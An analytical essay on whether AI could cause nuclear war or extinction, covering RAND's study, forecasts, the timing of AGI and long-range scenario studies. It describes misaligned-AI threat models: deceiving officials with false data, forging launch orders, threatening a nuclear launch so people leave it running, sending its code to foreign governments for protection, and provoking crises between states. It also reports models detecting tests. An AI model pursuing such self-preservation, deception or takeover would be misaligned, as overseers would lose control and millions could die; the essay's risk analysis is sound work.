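RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, examined three ways that AI could lead to nuclear use, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government could deliberately give AI a role in its nuclear decisions. An AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, with propaganda that makes an enemy look dangerous or with false technical data. Or it could take control of nuclear systems without permission, most likely through a cyberattack. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, says the report treats the last two as serious risks.

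Deception is probably the easiest of these, because officials who already have authority over the weapons would be the ones to use them. The false report about the Chinese ship led to plans to board it, although no one had meant to deceive. A misaligned AI could produce such reports on purpose, time them for a crisis and make them support each other. It would still have to fool many people who have separate sources and already expect enemies to lie to them.

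To launch weapons itself, an AI would need to forge an order that crews would accept. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI-enabled command system that shows its operators a perfect record of authentications while its hidden decision-making moves towards a launch. Human control would offer little protection, because the operators would see only what the AI showed them. But the example assumes a government has already let AI process launch orders, and no government has said it does.

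Current AI probably could not use nuclear weapons against humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that today's systems can't make humanity lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. But Rendall and colleagues point out that some AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them, and that leading models can often tell when they are being tested. A military could therefore test a model thoroughly and still not know how it would behave with real access.

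### Whether the war could kill everyone

In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American), Michael Vermeer explains the method of the RAND study he led. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, using nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

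The team supposed that an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. This overstates the number available, since many are in storage or due to be dismantled. Even so, people are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all, and there are not enough warheads to contaminate all usable farmland with fallout. If the AI targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would still produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

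In the largest war in the 2022 famine research, 4,400 weapons on urban targets kill 360 million people directly, or about 82,000 per weapon. At that rate, 12,000 weapons would kill very roughly a billion people, about an eighth of humanity. The real number would be lower, because the first few thousand weapons would already have hit the densest cities. Famine could kill several times as many people, but even the worst case in that research leaves enough food for a billion or more.

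The comparison with the dinosaurs is weaker evidence. Humans might die out after a smaller shock than the asteroid impact, or they might survive a larger one because they can store food and move.

Vermeer's team also listed four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction by any method:

- the goal of causing it
- control of the physical systems involved, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons
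- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep working after the people who maintain it had died

They thought it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. The last is necessary because the AI would have to keep killing after society collapsed, since a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the species. Nuclear weapons are badly suited to this because an AI that had used the world's arsenal on cities would have none left for people in the Arctic or on remote islands.

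A misaligned AI could combine nuclear weapons with a pathogen. According to RAND's report, the pathogen might not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then hit the remaining population centres. A disease that killed 99% would leave about 80 million people, and strikes on the largest groups could make the rest more vulnerable to the next disaster. The pathogen would still cause most of the deaths. RAND's team considered pathogens and the mass production of powerful greenhouse gases more credible routes to extinction than nuclear war, so an AI trying to kill everyone would probably not rely on nuclear weapons.

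These conclusions apply to present arsenals. A commenter on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* argues that a determined state could expand its arsenal to millions of warheads in about a decade, and to many more if AI and robots greatly increased economic growth. The commenter also expects an all-out war to involve biological weapons and swarms of drones, which might kill survivors in bunkers. These claims are speculative, but such a large arsenal would remove the limit on warheads that RAND's finding depends on.

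### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about both outcomes in its 2022 tournament. It defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and counted any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive as extinction. The table gives median forecasts for nuclear weapons causing each outcome by 2100. The last column divides the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast.

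| Group | Over 10% of humanity dies | Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 7.24% | 0.7% | 9.7% |
| Public (college graduates) | 10% | 2% | 20% |

The last column divides one median by another, which gives only a rough estimate of the chance that a war of that size would end in extinction. The estimate is about 1 in 50 from the superforecasters' answers and about 1 in 15 from those of the 13 nuclear experts.

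The nuclear experts put the probability of catastrophe twice as high as the superforecasters did, and the probability of extinction more than seven times as high. The institute suggests that the two groups may disagree more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Forecasters who thought extinction unlikely noted that most targets would be in the Northern Hemisphere.

Superforecasters also seem to expect wars later in the century to be deadlier. Extinction makes up 0.2% of their catastrophe risk up to 2030 and 1.9% up to 2100. Larger arsenals can't explain much of this increase, because their median forecast for 2040 was 13,500 warheads, up from 12,700 in 2024. They may have had worse weapons in mind, or the difference may be noise, since few people can reliably tell a 0.001% chance from a 0.01% chance. Other researchers, who define the outcome slightly differently, give estimates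 from 0.005% to 1.58% over about a century.

None of these forecasts specifically covers a war directed by an AI. Governments at war would probably stop once they had surrendered or achieved enough, but an AI whose goal was human extinction would continue. The forecasts may therefore understate how deadly such a war would be.

### Taking control without killing everyone

In its reply to RAND's study, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that RAND set too high a threshold, because those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about one in 8,000 of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, and the country then surrendered. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could decide later whether to kill everyone.

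A commenter on the reply argued that RAND had deliberately studied only extinction, and that losing control to an AI would not make nuclear weapons more capable of causing it. This is a fair defence of the study, but the larger danger remains.

The Dutch example is selective, however. German troops had already overrun much of the country when the bombs fell on Rotterdam. Bombing killed about 40,000 people in Britain over the following year, and Britain did not surrender. If an AI without an army destroyed a few cities, people might become more determined to switch it off.

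A nuclear war could also help a misaligned AI indirectly. One commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* worries that such a war could disrupt international cooperation and lead to the release of biological weapons while weakening defences against them. Governments would then struggle to act together against the AI.

### Why an AI that needs people would avoid war

A misaligned AI could be dangerous without hating people, because power helps with almost any goal and people might use their own power to disable or correct the AI. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) concludes that misaligned AGIs would therefore have an incentive to disempower humanity. But an AI that must survive to pursue its goals also has a reason to avoid nuclear war, which would destroy data centres, power grids and the factories that make spare parts.

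Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, argued in January 2026 that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed every human, or they would be "taking themselves down with us". Cotra considers AIs self-sufficient if they could keep their machines running and keep making copies of themselves even if all humans suddenly died. They would have to mine materials, make chips, build power stations and repair the robots that did all this.

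In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI might stop needing humans. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of their disagreement is about robots. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. After ten years they will have made about 10 million, which might be enough to support a fair number of AIs. Lee doubts that robots will soon be as durable as people. The factories would make about 5 million robots in the tenth year, but if each lasted a week, only about 100,000 would be working at any time.

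Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people a mostly automated economy would still need. Cotra suggests it might be thousands, while Lee guesses tens of millions, spread across mines, forests and telephone lines worldwide. Lee adds that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because much of what the workers know is not written down. Cotra replies that AI companies will have trained their systems on that knowledge, or the systems will be able to work it out by experiment.

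If Lee is right, even a nuclear war that most people survived would endanger an AI, because it could kill the specialists the AI needed or cut them off from their suppliers.

An AI population that no longer needed people would lose this restraint, but it would also have less use for nuclear war. If it ran its own mines and factories, it would probably run most armies too, and could take control without destroying its own power stations. So an AI would have little reason to start a nuclear war, whether or not it still needed people.

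The exceptions are an AI that does not care about surviving and one that expects people to shut it down. If an AI cares only about survival and thinks it has a 5% chance of surviving a nuclear war, it should prefer war only if it is more than 95% sure that people will otherwise shut it down. That condition is demanding, but a cornered AI might meet it. The AI might also misjudge its chance of surviving the war.

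Rendall and colleagues describe how people and an AI could each have an incentive to strike first, even though both would prefer to cooperate. People might fear that the AI was about to gain the upper hand, while the AI might expect them to try to shut it down. Analysts have considered using the effects of nuclear weapons as a last resort against an AI out of human control, though the collateral damage would be grave. An AI that expected such an attack would have a reason to disable the weapons or persuade people not to use them.

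### Threats and foreign protectors

An AI could also benefit from nuclear weapons without firing any. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might hack into critical systems to gain bargaining leverage. If those systems included nuclear command, it could threaten a launch unless people left it running.

A nuclear threat from an AI would have some of the same weaknesses as a threat between nuclear powers. People would know that an all-out war would probably destroy the AI too, so they might not believe a threat to start one. A threat to fire one weapon would be more credible. But the AI would have to prove that it had access to the weapon, and the proof might show engineers how to cut off that access.

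A government's protection might be more useful to a misaligned AI. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that an AI could send its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. If one of those governments had nuclear weapons, other countries could not bomb the AI's new data centres without attacking a nuclear power. Nuclear deterrence would then protect the AI even if it controlled no warheads, although it would still need a host with enough chips to run it.

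### Setting states against each other

An AI could also benefit from a crisis between governments, since states preparing to fight each other are unlikely to cooperate against it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises, begun in spring 2025, that show how this might happen. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials, advised a fictional president after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, they did not know who was responsible.

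Participants said that if China had launched the attack, it would be an act of war, and the United States would have to respond assertively and prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They thought doing both would be very hard.

About a week later in the scenario, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were now taking over factories. By then, a president who had blamed China might already have sent forces towards Taiwan. Four exercises with an invented attack can't show how likely that mistake is, but in the scenario the AI could bring two nuclear powers closer to war without having access to a nuclear weapon or planning to start a war.

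A misaligned AI that deliberately provoked such a crisis would also be taking a risk. It might want the two governments to distrust each other for a few months, but it might be no better than they are at judging when a confrontation will escalate out of control.

The participants found some measures worth taking no matter who was responsible, including strengthening cyberdefences for military command and communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted the government to get better at tracing AI-enabled attacks, so that a president would not have to choose between confronting China and asking for its help before knowing who was behind an attack.

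## Whether nuclear risk is a reason to build AGI sooner

Nuclear risk is a weak reason to build AGI sooner. If AGI ended the danger of nuclear war, building it sooner would mean fewer years of exposure. But on the median nuclear expert's figures, ten more years without AGI add about a 2.5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe, and humanity would probably recover from most such catastrophes. If the same ten years made AGI even slightly less likely to go permanently wrong, waiting would be better for the long-term future. People who care mainly about those alive today have a stronger reason to hurry, but that reason is mostly old age and disease, which kill far more people than nuclear war probably will.

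### State risks and step risks

This argument draws on the distinction between state risks and step risks that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a dangerous condition and grows with the time spent in it. A step risk comes from making a particular transition, and going faster doesn't necessarily reduce it, as in Bostrom's example of crossing a minefield.

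Nuclear war is mainly a state risk, because the chance of war recurs every year that countries keep nuclear weapons. AGI is mainly a step risk, because the danger peaks when people first build AI that could overpower them. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, expects total risk to stop rising soon after superintelligence arrives, because by then either a catastrophe has happened or people have an aligned superintelligence that can protect them from other risks. On that view, building AGI a year sooner removes a year of nuclear risk.

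Bostrom thought the state risks of the world before AI were low compared with AI's step risk. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to part of the book, reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Nobody has seen any sign of alien civilisations, so something may usually destroy them before they spread through space. That is probably a danger that comes before AI rather than misaligned AI, because an AI that had taken over its planet could spread too, and people would see it. Nuclear war is a poor candidate, though, since it would have to destroy nearly every civilisation that got that far, and even the largest war possible today would probably leave survivors.

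### The break-even point

Suppose nuclear catastrophe has an annual hazard $h$, and a share $s$ of such catastrophes permanently ruin the long-term future, through extinction or through a collapse or tyranny that never ends. If AGI would end the danger, delaying it by $T$ years costs

$$s\,(1-e^{-hT})$$

If the annual risk of a nuclear catastrophe is 0.25%, the chance of one during a ten-year delay in building AGI is about 2.5%. If 5% of such catastrophes ruin the future, the delay adds about 0.12 percentage points to the risk of a ruined future. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of permanent disaster from AI by more than that, for example from 10% to 9.8%. The table gives the break-even reduction, in percentage points, for other assumptions.

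| Annual hazard | 1% of catastrophes ruin the future | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (median superforecaster) | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| 0.25% (median expert) | 0.025 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 1% (upper-quartile expert) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

The share of catastrophes that ruin the future is the weaker of the two inputs. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* puts the chance of extinction at one in a million even if a nuclear war leaves the world short of food, and expects a full recovery from almost any collapse. It estimates the overall extinction risk from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion per year, but acknowledges that such a low estimate deserves suspicion, because the chance that the model is wrong is much larger than the risk it gives. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the nuclear experts' medians implied that about 7% of catastrophes much larger than a war that kills 10 million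 people would end in extinction. Lasting tyranny would add to that share, so 5% is defensible but probably high for a war that kills 10 million.

McAleese uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that nuclear war has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. The median expert's estimate of the risk implies a 22% chance of a nuclear catastrophe over the same period, so Ord's figure would mean that only about 0.5% of nuclear catastrophes lead to an existential one.

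McAleese guesses that superintelligence would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it had arrived in 2022, and that safety research would need about 50 years to solve the problem. On those guesses, each year of research lowers the risk by an average of one percentage point. That is about 300 times McAleese's combined risk from nuclear war, climate change, natural pandemics and natural disasters, which is 0.003% a year. The guess about safety research has little support, but a ten-year delay would still reach the 0.12-point break-even if the yearly reduction were 80 times smaller.

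Other new technologies are a stronger reason to build AGI sooner than nuclear weapons are. Ord's estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics and from less familiar man-made dangers add up to about 8% over a century. If spread evenly, that is 0.8 percentage points a decade, more than six times the nuclear risk added by a decade's delay. An aligned superintelligence might protect humanity from those dangers, but building it sooner would leave less time to make it safe.

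### Counting people alive today

The break-even point changes a great deal if the aim is to save people who are alive now. The next table expresses the harm from a ten-year delay as an equivalent chance of AI killing all 8 billion of them. It uses the median expert's estimate of the hazard and assumes that a nuclear catastrophe kills a billion people, far above the 10 million minimum.

| What counts as a cost of delay | Break-even cut in AI risk (percentage points) |
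|---|---|
| Permanent ruin of the long-term future | 0.12 |
| Deaths from nuclear war | 0.3 |
| Deaths from all causes | 8 |

The last row assumes that AGI would prevent every death from its first day, which is far too generous. But even an AGI that prevented a tenth of the roughly 620 million deaths that occur in ten years (about 170,000 a day) would save more people than the 25 million who would die in nuclear war on average.

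In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) bases a case for speed on these ordinary deaths, comparing AGI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old is today, the average would be about 1,400 years left. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. The threshold is this high mainly because of the assumption about ageing. If AGI raised the average only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%.

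People can also choose to wait while AGI gets safer. In Bostrom's model, the annual death rate is $m_0 = 1/40$ before AGI and $m_1 = 1/1{,}400$ after a successful launch. The chance that AGI kills everyone starts at $p_0$ and falls at a continuous rate $r$. The delay that gives the longest average life is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

If AGI built now would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years, by which time the risk would still be 19%. The possibility of nuclear war hardly changes the best delay. Adding a 0.25% annual chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity shortens it by about a month. If the war killed half of humanity instead, it would shorten the delay by less than five months.

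Someone who cared only about the long-term future would wait much longer. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs accumulating background risk against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would reduce AI risk by no more than the background risk of waiting that year. If nuclear war is the only background risk, 5% of catastrophes ruin the future and AI risk falls by a tenth each year, the best time is after about 57 years, when AI risk is roughly 0.1%. Binder was nonetheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

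Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't settle which of these aims is right. In a foreword to the online version, he says he had originally planned to include an analysis for the long-term future but had to set it aside. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Caution can also come from ordinary risk aversion. In the models of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who gets sharply less benefit from each extra unit of consumption will accept very little risk of extinction, however much faster AI makes the economy grow.

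### Whether faster progress is safer in general

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make a more general argument for speed in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They suppose that the annual risk of catastrophe depends on the level of technology. If the world has to pass through a dangerous stage to reach a safe one, moving faster shortens the dangerous stage. Stopping would be the worst choice, because even a small annual risk makes catastrophe almost certain if it continues forever. In their example, if the world returned to its state in 1924, life might be safer at first, but people would have to get through the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century again.

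They also expect richer societies to spend more on safety, so risk should rise and later fall as technology advances. In one of their examples, where the annual risk is 0.1% and rising by 2% a year, civilisation has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

For step risks the result is less clear. Suppose the danger per year of developing a technology is proportional to the speed of development raised to the power $\zeta$. Doubling the speed halves the time needed, so it multiplies the total risk by $2^{\zeta-1}$. If $\zeta$ is 1, speed makes no difference, as in the minefield. If $\zeta$ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. According to the abstract of a 2025 version of the paper, the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

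None of this shows that AGI should come sooner. The result that speed reduces risk holds when all technologies advance together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that it does not cover bringing some forward and leaving others behind, which a rush to AGI would do if safety research didn't keep up. They also assume that governments manage risk well. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of an early version of the model, objects that fear of conquest can make states spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. This objection is a serious problem for applying the model to nuclear weapons, since the richest country in the world has one of the two largest arsenals.

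### Whether AGI would end nuclear danger

AGI would not remove any warheads by itself. Somebody would have to use it to disarm nuclear states by force, which would be extremely dangerous, or to help them reach an agreement. Bostrom expects that an aligned superintelligence could advise leaders on the consequences of their decisions and help them coordinate to avoid war.

Verification is probably the most promising. States can't cut their arsenals very far without better inspections, because small-scale cheating matters more as the numbers fall. If both sides have 1,000 warheads, 20 hidden ones change little, but if both have promised to have none, 20 could be decisive. AI could search satellite pictures, shipping records and electricity use for undeclared sites. It could also help with the old problem that measurements good enough to prove a warhead is real may reveal its design. A sealed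 device could take the measurements and report only "yes" or "no", provided both sides trusted it. But AI good enough to find hidden warheads could also help an attacker target them.

AI could also mediate. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. One would accept 40 or more and the other would give up as much as 60, but neither will admit it, for fear of getting a worse deal. Each could tell a trusted AI its limit, and the AI could propose 50 without revealing either number. But both would still have a reason to lie to the AI. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a deal whenever one is possible if both sides can lie about their limits and refuse to take part. Better AI wouldn't change this result, though it might find more things to trade.

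Credible agreements are the hardest of the three because of the commitment problem between a rising state and its rival. Two states might put some of their AI chips in a shared data centre run by software both had inspected. The software would shut out either side if it broke the agreement. This would restrain the stronger state only while it needed those chips.

Much of this could be done with AI well short of superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends starting now on AI tools for making deals and giving advice, so that they are widely used before AI progress becomes very fast. It also argues that any agreement between states to share power after AGI must be made before AGI arrives. Nuclear risk is therefore a good reason to build tools for verification and negotiation, but this does not make it a reason to build AGI sooner.

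The first years after AGI could also be more dangerous than the years before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the events of the past century happen ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that he and his colleagues would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. AI advisers might help, but leaders would still need time to think and to consult each other.

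The break-even calculation is sensitive to this. If AGI has an even chance of ending nuclear danger and otherwise leaves it unchanged, the risk added by a ten-year delay halves to 0.06 percentage points. If AGI has an even chance of ending the danger and otherwise doubles the annual hazard, the average hazard is the same with AGI as without it, so nuclear war gives no reason to build AGI sooner.

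### Whether racing would raise the risk

Countries would probably get AGI sooner by racing for it, but the race could itself lead to war. If a race brought AGI forward from 20 years away to 10 but doubled the annual risk of nuclear war, the total risk before AGI would be the same. If the race more than doubled the annual risk, the total would be higher.

A badly run delay could raise the risk too. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire, including an international agreement that leads to conflict when countries accuse each other of cheating. A national pause that exempts the armed forces could push AI towards military uses. McAleese adds that if hardware kept getting cheaper during a pause, more groups could build superintelligence, including some too poor to pay for a safety team.

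### Whether people would use a delay well

A ten-year delay may improve safety much less at one time than at another. Bostrom expects safety research to progress moderately while researchers can study only weaker systems, very rapidly for weeks or months once they have an AGI to test, and then fast for perhaps another year, after which the easy problems run out. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it widely.

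Nuclear risk is almost irrelevant to a pause that short. At the median expert's hazard, one year of delay lowers the long-term measure by about 0.0125 percentage points. Even if the hazard were five times higher then, the loss would be about 0.06 points, and a year of testing the actual system could plausibly raise the measure by far more.

It is less clear that anyone could pause at the right time. A company can delay safely only while it stays ahead, and Bostrom notes that leads are now a few months. If the United States and China were level, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. A longer ban would need stronger enforcement, and Bostrom fears that it could become permanent or lead to a more totalitarian world.

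### Macías and Yudkowsky

Arturo Macías and Eliezer Yudkowsky reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether to risk AGI to escape nuclear war or the reverse. Macías sees AGI as a way out of nuclear danger. He accepts that humanity would survive a first large nuclear war, but thinks no open society would. He expects the war to leave a poor, overcrowded world under military rulers, which would face the same choice about AGI again after perhaps 2,000 years. He thinks present institutions can't manage nuclear weapons safely, and he asks whether anyone has a better remedy than AGI.

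One critic replied that Macías had asserted most of this without evidence, noting that neither world war caused a general collapse of society and that many vehicles and phones might still work after an electromagnetic pulse. The critic also questioned whether Macías was using "existential risk" in its usual sense, since a war could kill half of humanity without permanently ruining its future. Civilisation eventually recovers in Macías's own story, so the nuclear war in it is a terrible delay rather than a permanent loss.

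His argument is stronger over long periods. At 0.25% a year, the chance of avoiding a nuclear catastrophe is 78% over a century but only 8% over a thousand years. That is a good reason not to rely on deterrence forever, but it does little to show that AGI should arrive in 2032 instead of 2042. Even if half of all nuclear catastrophes ruined the future, a ten-year delay would raise the chance of a ruined future by 1.2 percentage points, and the delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced AI risk by more than that.

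In his 2023 proposal for an international ban, Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large AI training runs. He ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Bostrom says Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares regard superintelligence as almost certain doom. They still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, perhaps with help from genetically enhanced humans.

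If Yudkowsky is right about AI, his conclusion follows fairly easily. If a ban would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and 5% of nuclear catastrophes ruin the future, the ban would be worth up to a 20% risk of causing a nuclear catastrophe. Counting only present lives, and assuming that a nuclear catastrophe kills a billion people, the limit is 8%. If the ban would cut the chance of extinction by 90 points, almost any risk of nuclear war would be worth taking by either calculation. But someone who thinks the ban would cut it by only a tenth of a point should accept no more than a 2% risk counting the long-term future, or 0.8% counting only present lives.

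These limits assume that the ban would work. If a war only delayed AI by a decade and left frightened survivors who then built it less carefully, the world would have suffered the war and kept most of the AI risk. A government could also threaten war over a training run it had misunderstood, or fail to find one its rival had hidden. Supporters of a ban can answer that the threat is meant to make violations rare, and that if every nuclear power signed the treaty, enforcement would seldom involve attacking one. The main danger would then be a nuclear power that refused to sign or was caught cheating, and the states enforcing the ban would have to decide whether to carry out the threat.

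## How general studies of the world in 2040 to 2055 treat war and AI

Four large studies of the world in 2040 to 2055 contain 19 scenarios between them. None clearly includes a nuclear war, and only one includes AI close to AGI. Planners have some good reasons for leaving nuclear war out, but their scenarios then cover only futures in which deterrence holds. Most of the scenarios also assume AI will advance slowly enough for older trends to continue, which looks doubtful in late 2026.

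### How planners build a scenario

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, which an organisation uses to test its plans. Planners usually write several, since a plan that works in only one of them is fragile. The oil company Shell has used scenarios since the 1970s, and many governments and international bodies now use them too.

*International Security in 2045* (Grand-Clément, 2023) sets out five possible worlds for that year, when the United Nations turns 100. Grand-Clément developed them for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, with a core group of 15 experts in disarmament, health, climate, economics and other fields. They began with 73 factors that could shape the world, from urbanisation to the control of nuclear weapons technology.

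To shorten the list, each expert rated how strongly every factor influenced every other on a scale from 0 to 3, which required 5,256 ratings. For more than 2,200 of them, some experts answered 0 and others 3. The group debated 14 of these disagreements in a workshop, and the project team settled most of the rest itself. Software then picked out the most influential factors, the team merged some that overlapped, and the experts voted on the borderline ones, leaving 20 factors.

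For each of the 20 factors, the team wrote three to five projections of how it could develop by 2045. For example, the world might have one dominant power, two superpowers or several spheres of influence, or states might lose their authority altogether. Choosing one projection for each factor gives about 287 billion combinations, most of which make little sense, so the experts rated how well each pair of projections fitted together, from 1 (inconsistent) to 5 (highly consistent). Software searched for combinations with high ratings and grouped similar ones into five clusters, and the team wrote a story around each cluster.

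The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used a similar method for its four scenarios of 2050. In *Beyond Tomorrow*, Lang, Iny and colleagues (2026) started from more than 100 trends, chose 20, and combined possible endpoints that were consistent with each other. They also gave each scenario 20 figures, such as economic growth and defence spending.

Grand-Clément told the team to be creative with projections without including "wildcards or improbable developments". Anything the team ruled out at that stage could not appear in a scenario, however well it fitted with everything else, because a consistency test only checks whether the listed projections fit together.

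### What happens to nuclear weapons

UNIDIR's long list of factors included access to nuclear weapons technology and the intensity of conflict, which went up to wars fought with weapons of mass destruction. Access to nuclear weapons technology did not make the shortlist. The most violent projection for the intensity of conflict was conventional war with a risk of nuclear escalation, and no projection included the use of nuclear weapons.

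This has an odd effect on "Paradise Lost", the bleakest of the five scenarios. Superpowers fight each other directly, nobody is willing to end the wars, and there is no longer any way to hold states to international rules, but the fighting is mainly conventional. People who discussed the scenario in workshops noticed the gap. Some feared that a government would use weapons of mass destruction to break the cycle of conflict. In a questionnaire with 34 responses, the projections behind "Paradise Lost" were a 61% match for the future that participants expected and a 2% match for the one they wanted. (These scores are not probabilities. "War and Peace", a new cold war fought through proxies, scored 70% as an expected future.)

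Leaving nuclear war out of "Paradise Lost" is more reasonable than it seems. The median nuclear expert in the 2024 survey thought that a conflict between Russia and the United States would roughly triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, to about 15%, so even in such a world a catastrophe is unlikely. But the same is true of every other scenario. If each one leaves out nuclear catastrophe because it is unlikely, the whole set will contain none, even though the risk in each world is 5% to 15%.

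BCG's "Battling Blocs" has the same problem. Hostile blocs spend 7% of the world's income on defence, more than the 6.2% spent in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis. Their allies fight regional wars, and in 2038 the major powers narrowly avoid a third world war after a confrontation in the Western Pacific. Lang and colleagues don't explain how the powers avoid it. Tension continues for another 12 years without anyone using a nuclear weapon.

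Lang and colleagues put unlikely but drastic events in a separate chapter on shocks. The ten they list include a pathogen that infects 90% of humanity, a cure for ageing and a war in space, but not nuclear war. They come close to discussing nuclear war in their account of the space war, where they warn that a conflict could escalate quickly if a country feared losing its early-warning satellites. They then discuss the loss of satellite navigation and weather forecasts, and suggest that businesses might have to go back to printed maps.

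The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) describes five pathways to 2055. In one, trade wars, failed arms control and the emergence of new nuclear powers lead to a "devastating regional conflict", after which the world economy breaks up. The report raises the question of whether nuclear weapons would still work as the ultimate deterrent in such a world, but it does not say whether anyone uses them in the conflict. In another pathway, climate change, a new pandemic and fear of nuclear proliferation help push states to cooperate.

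The US National Intelligence Council, which coordinates long-range analysis for the American intelligence agencies, judged in *Global Trends 2040* (2021) that growing rivalry made the spread of nuclear weapons, and possibly their use, more likely. In "Separate Silos", one of the report's five scenarios, states with powerful neighbours speed up their nuclear weapons programmes, but none of the five includes a nuclear war.

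### How much AI the studies assume

UNIDIR's scenarios hardly mention AI by name and treat it as one of several "emerging technologies". Of the team's five projections for innovation, four are about which countries and people benefit from it, and in the fifth it has stalled. In none of them does innovation greatly accelerate, so no scenario could include that.

Unluckily, the experts held their workshop on consistency on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Grand-Clément acknowledges that current events can influence which factors experts choose, and suggests that the recent pandemic may be why healthcare made the shortlist. She gives the metaverse, a shared virtual world that technology companies were then promoting, as an example of a factor that fast progress might one day add to the list.

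The UK Ministry of Defence expects societies and economies to depend increasingly on AI, one of 22 trends it identifies. Its official summary includes questions about whether computer chips will keep improving at their old pace and how people will adapt to new technology, but not about what would happen if AI surpassed humans. The American intelligence analysts describe AGI as something that might one day exist, but do not build a scenario on it.

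The exception is BCG's "AI Abundance" scenario, in which governments leave AI unregulated until the early 2030s. Cyberattacks then disable hospitals, power grids and transport, affecting more than a billion people. Most people assume that rival states are responsible. The attacks end with a treaty in 2035 that opens the largest AI models to inspection and creates an international regulator. General-purpose robots follow in 2041. By 2050 some companies have no human employees, and most of the remaining jobs are in care, manual trades and AI supervision.

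The happy ending depends on how governments respond to the attacks. American policy in 2018 allowed for nuclear retaliation against a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and few real attacks could do more damage than the ones in the scenario. Yet nobody in the scenario retaliates with force, and defence spending in 2050 is almost the same share of income as today.

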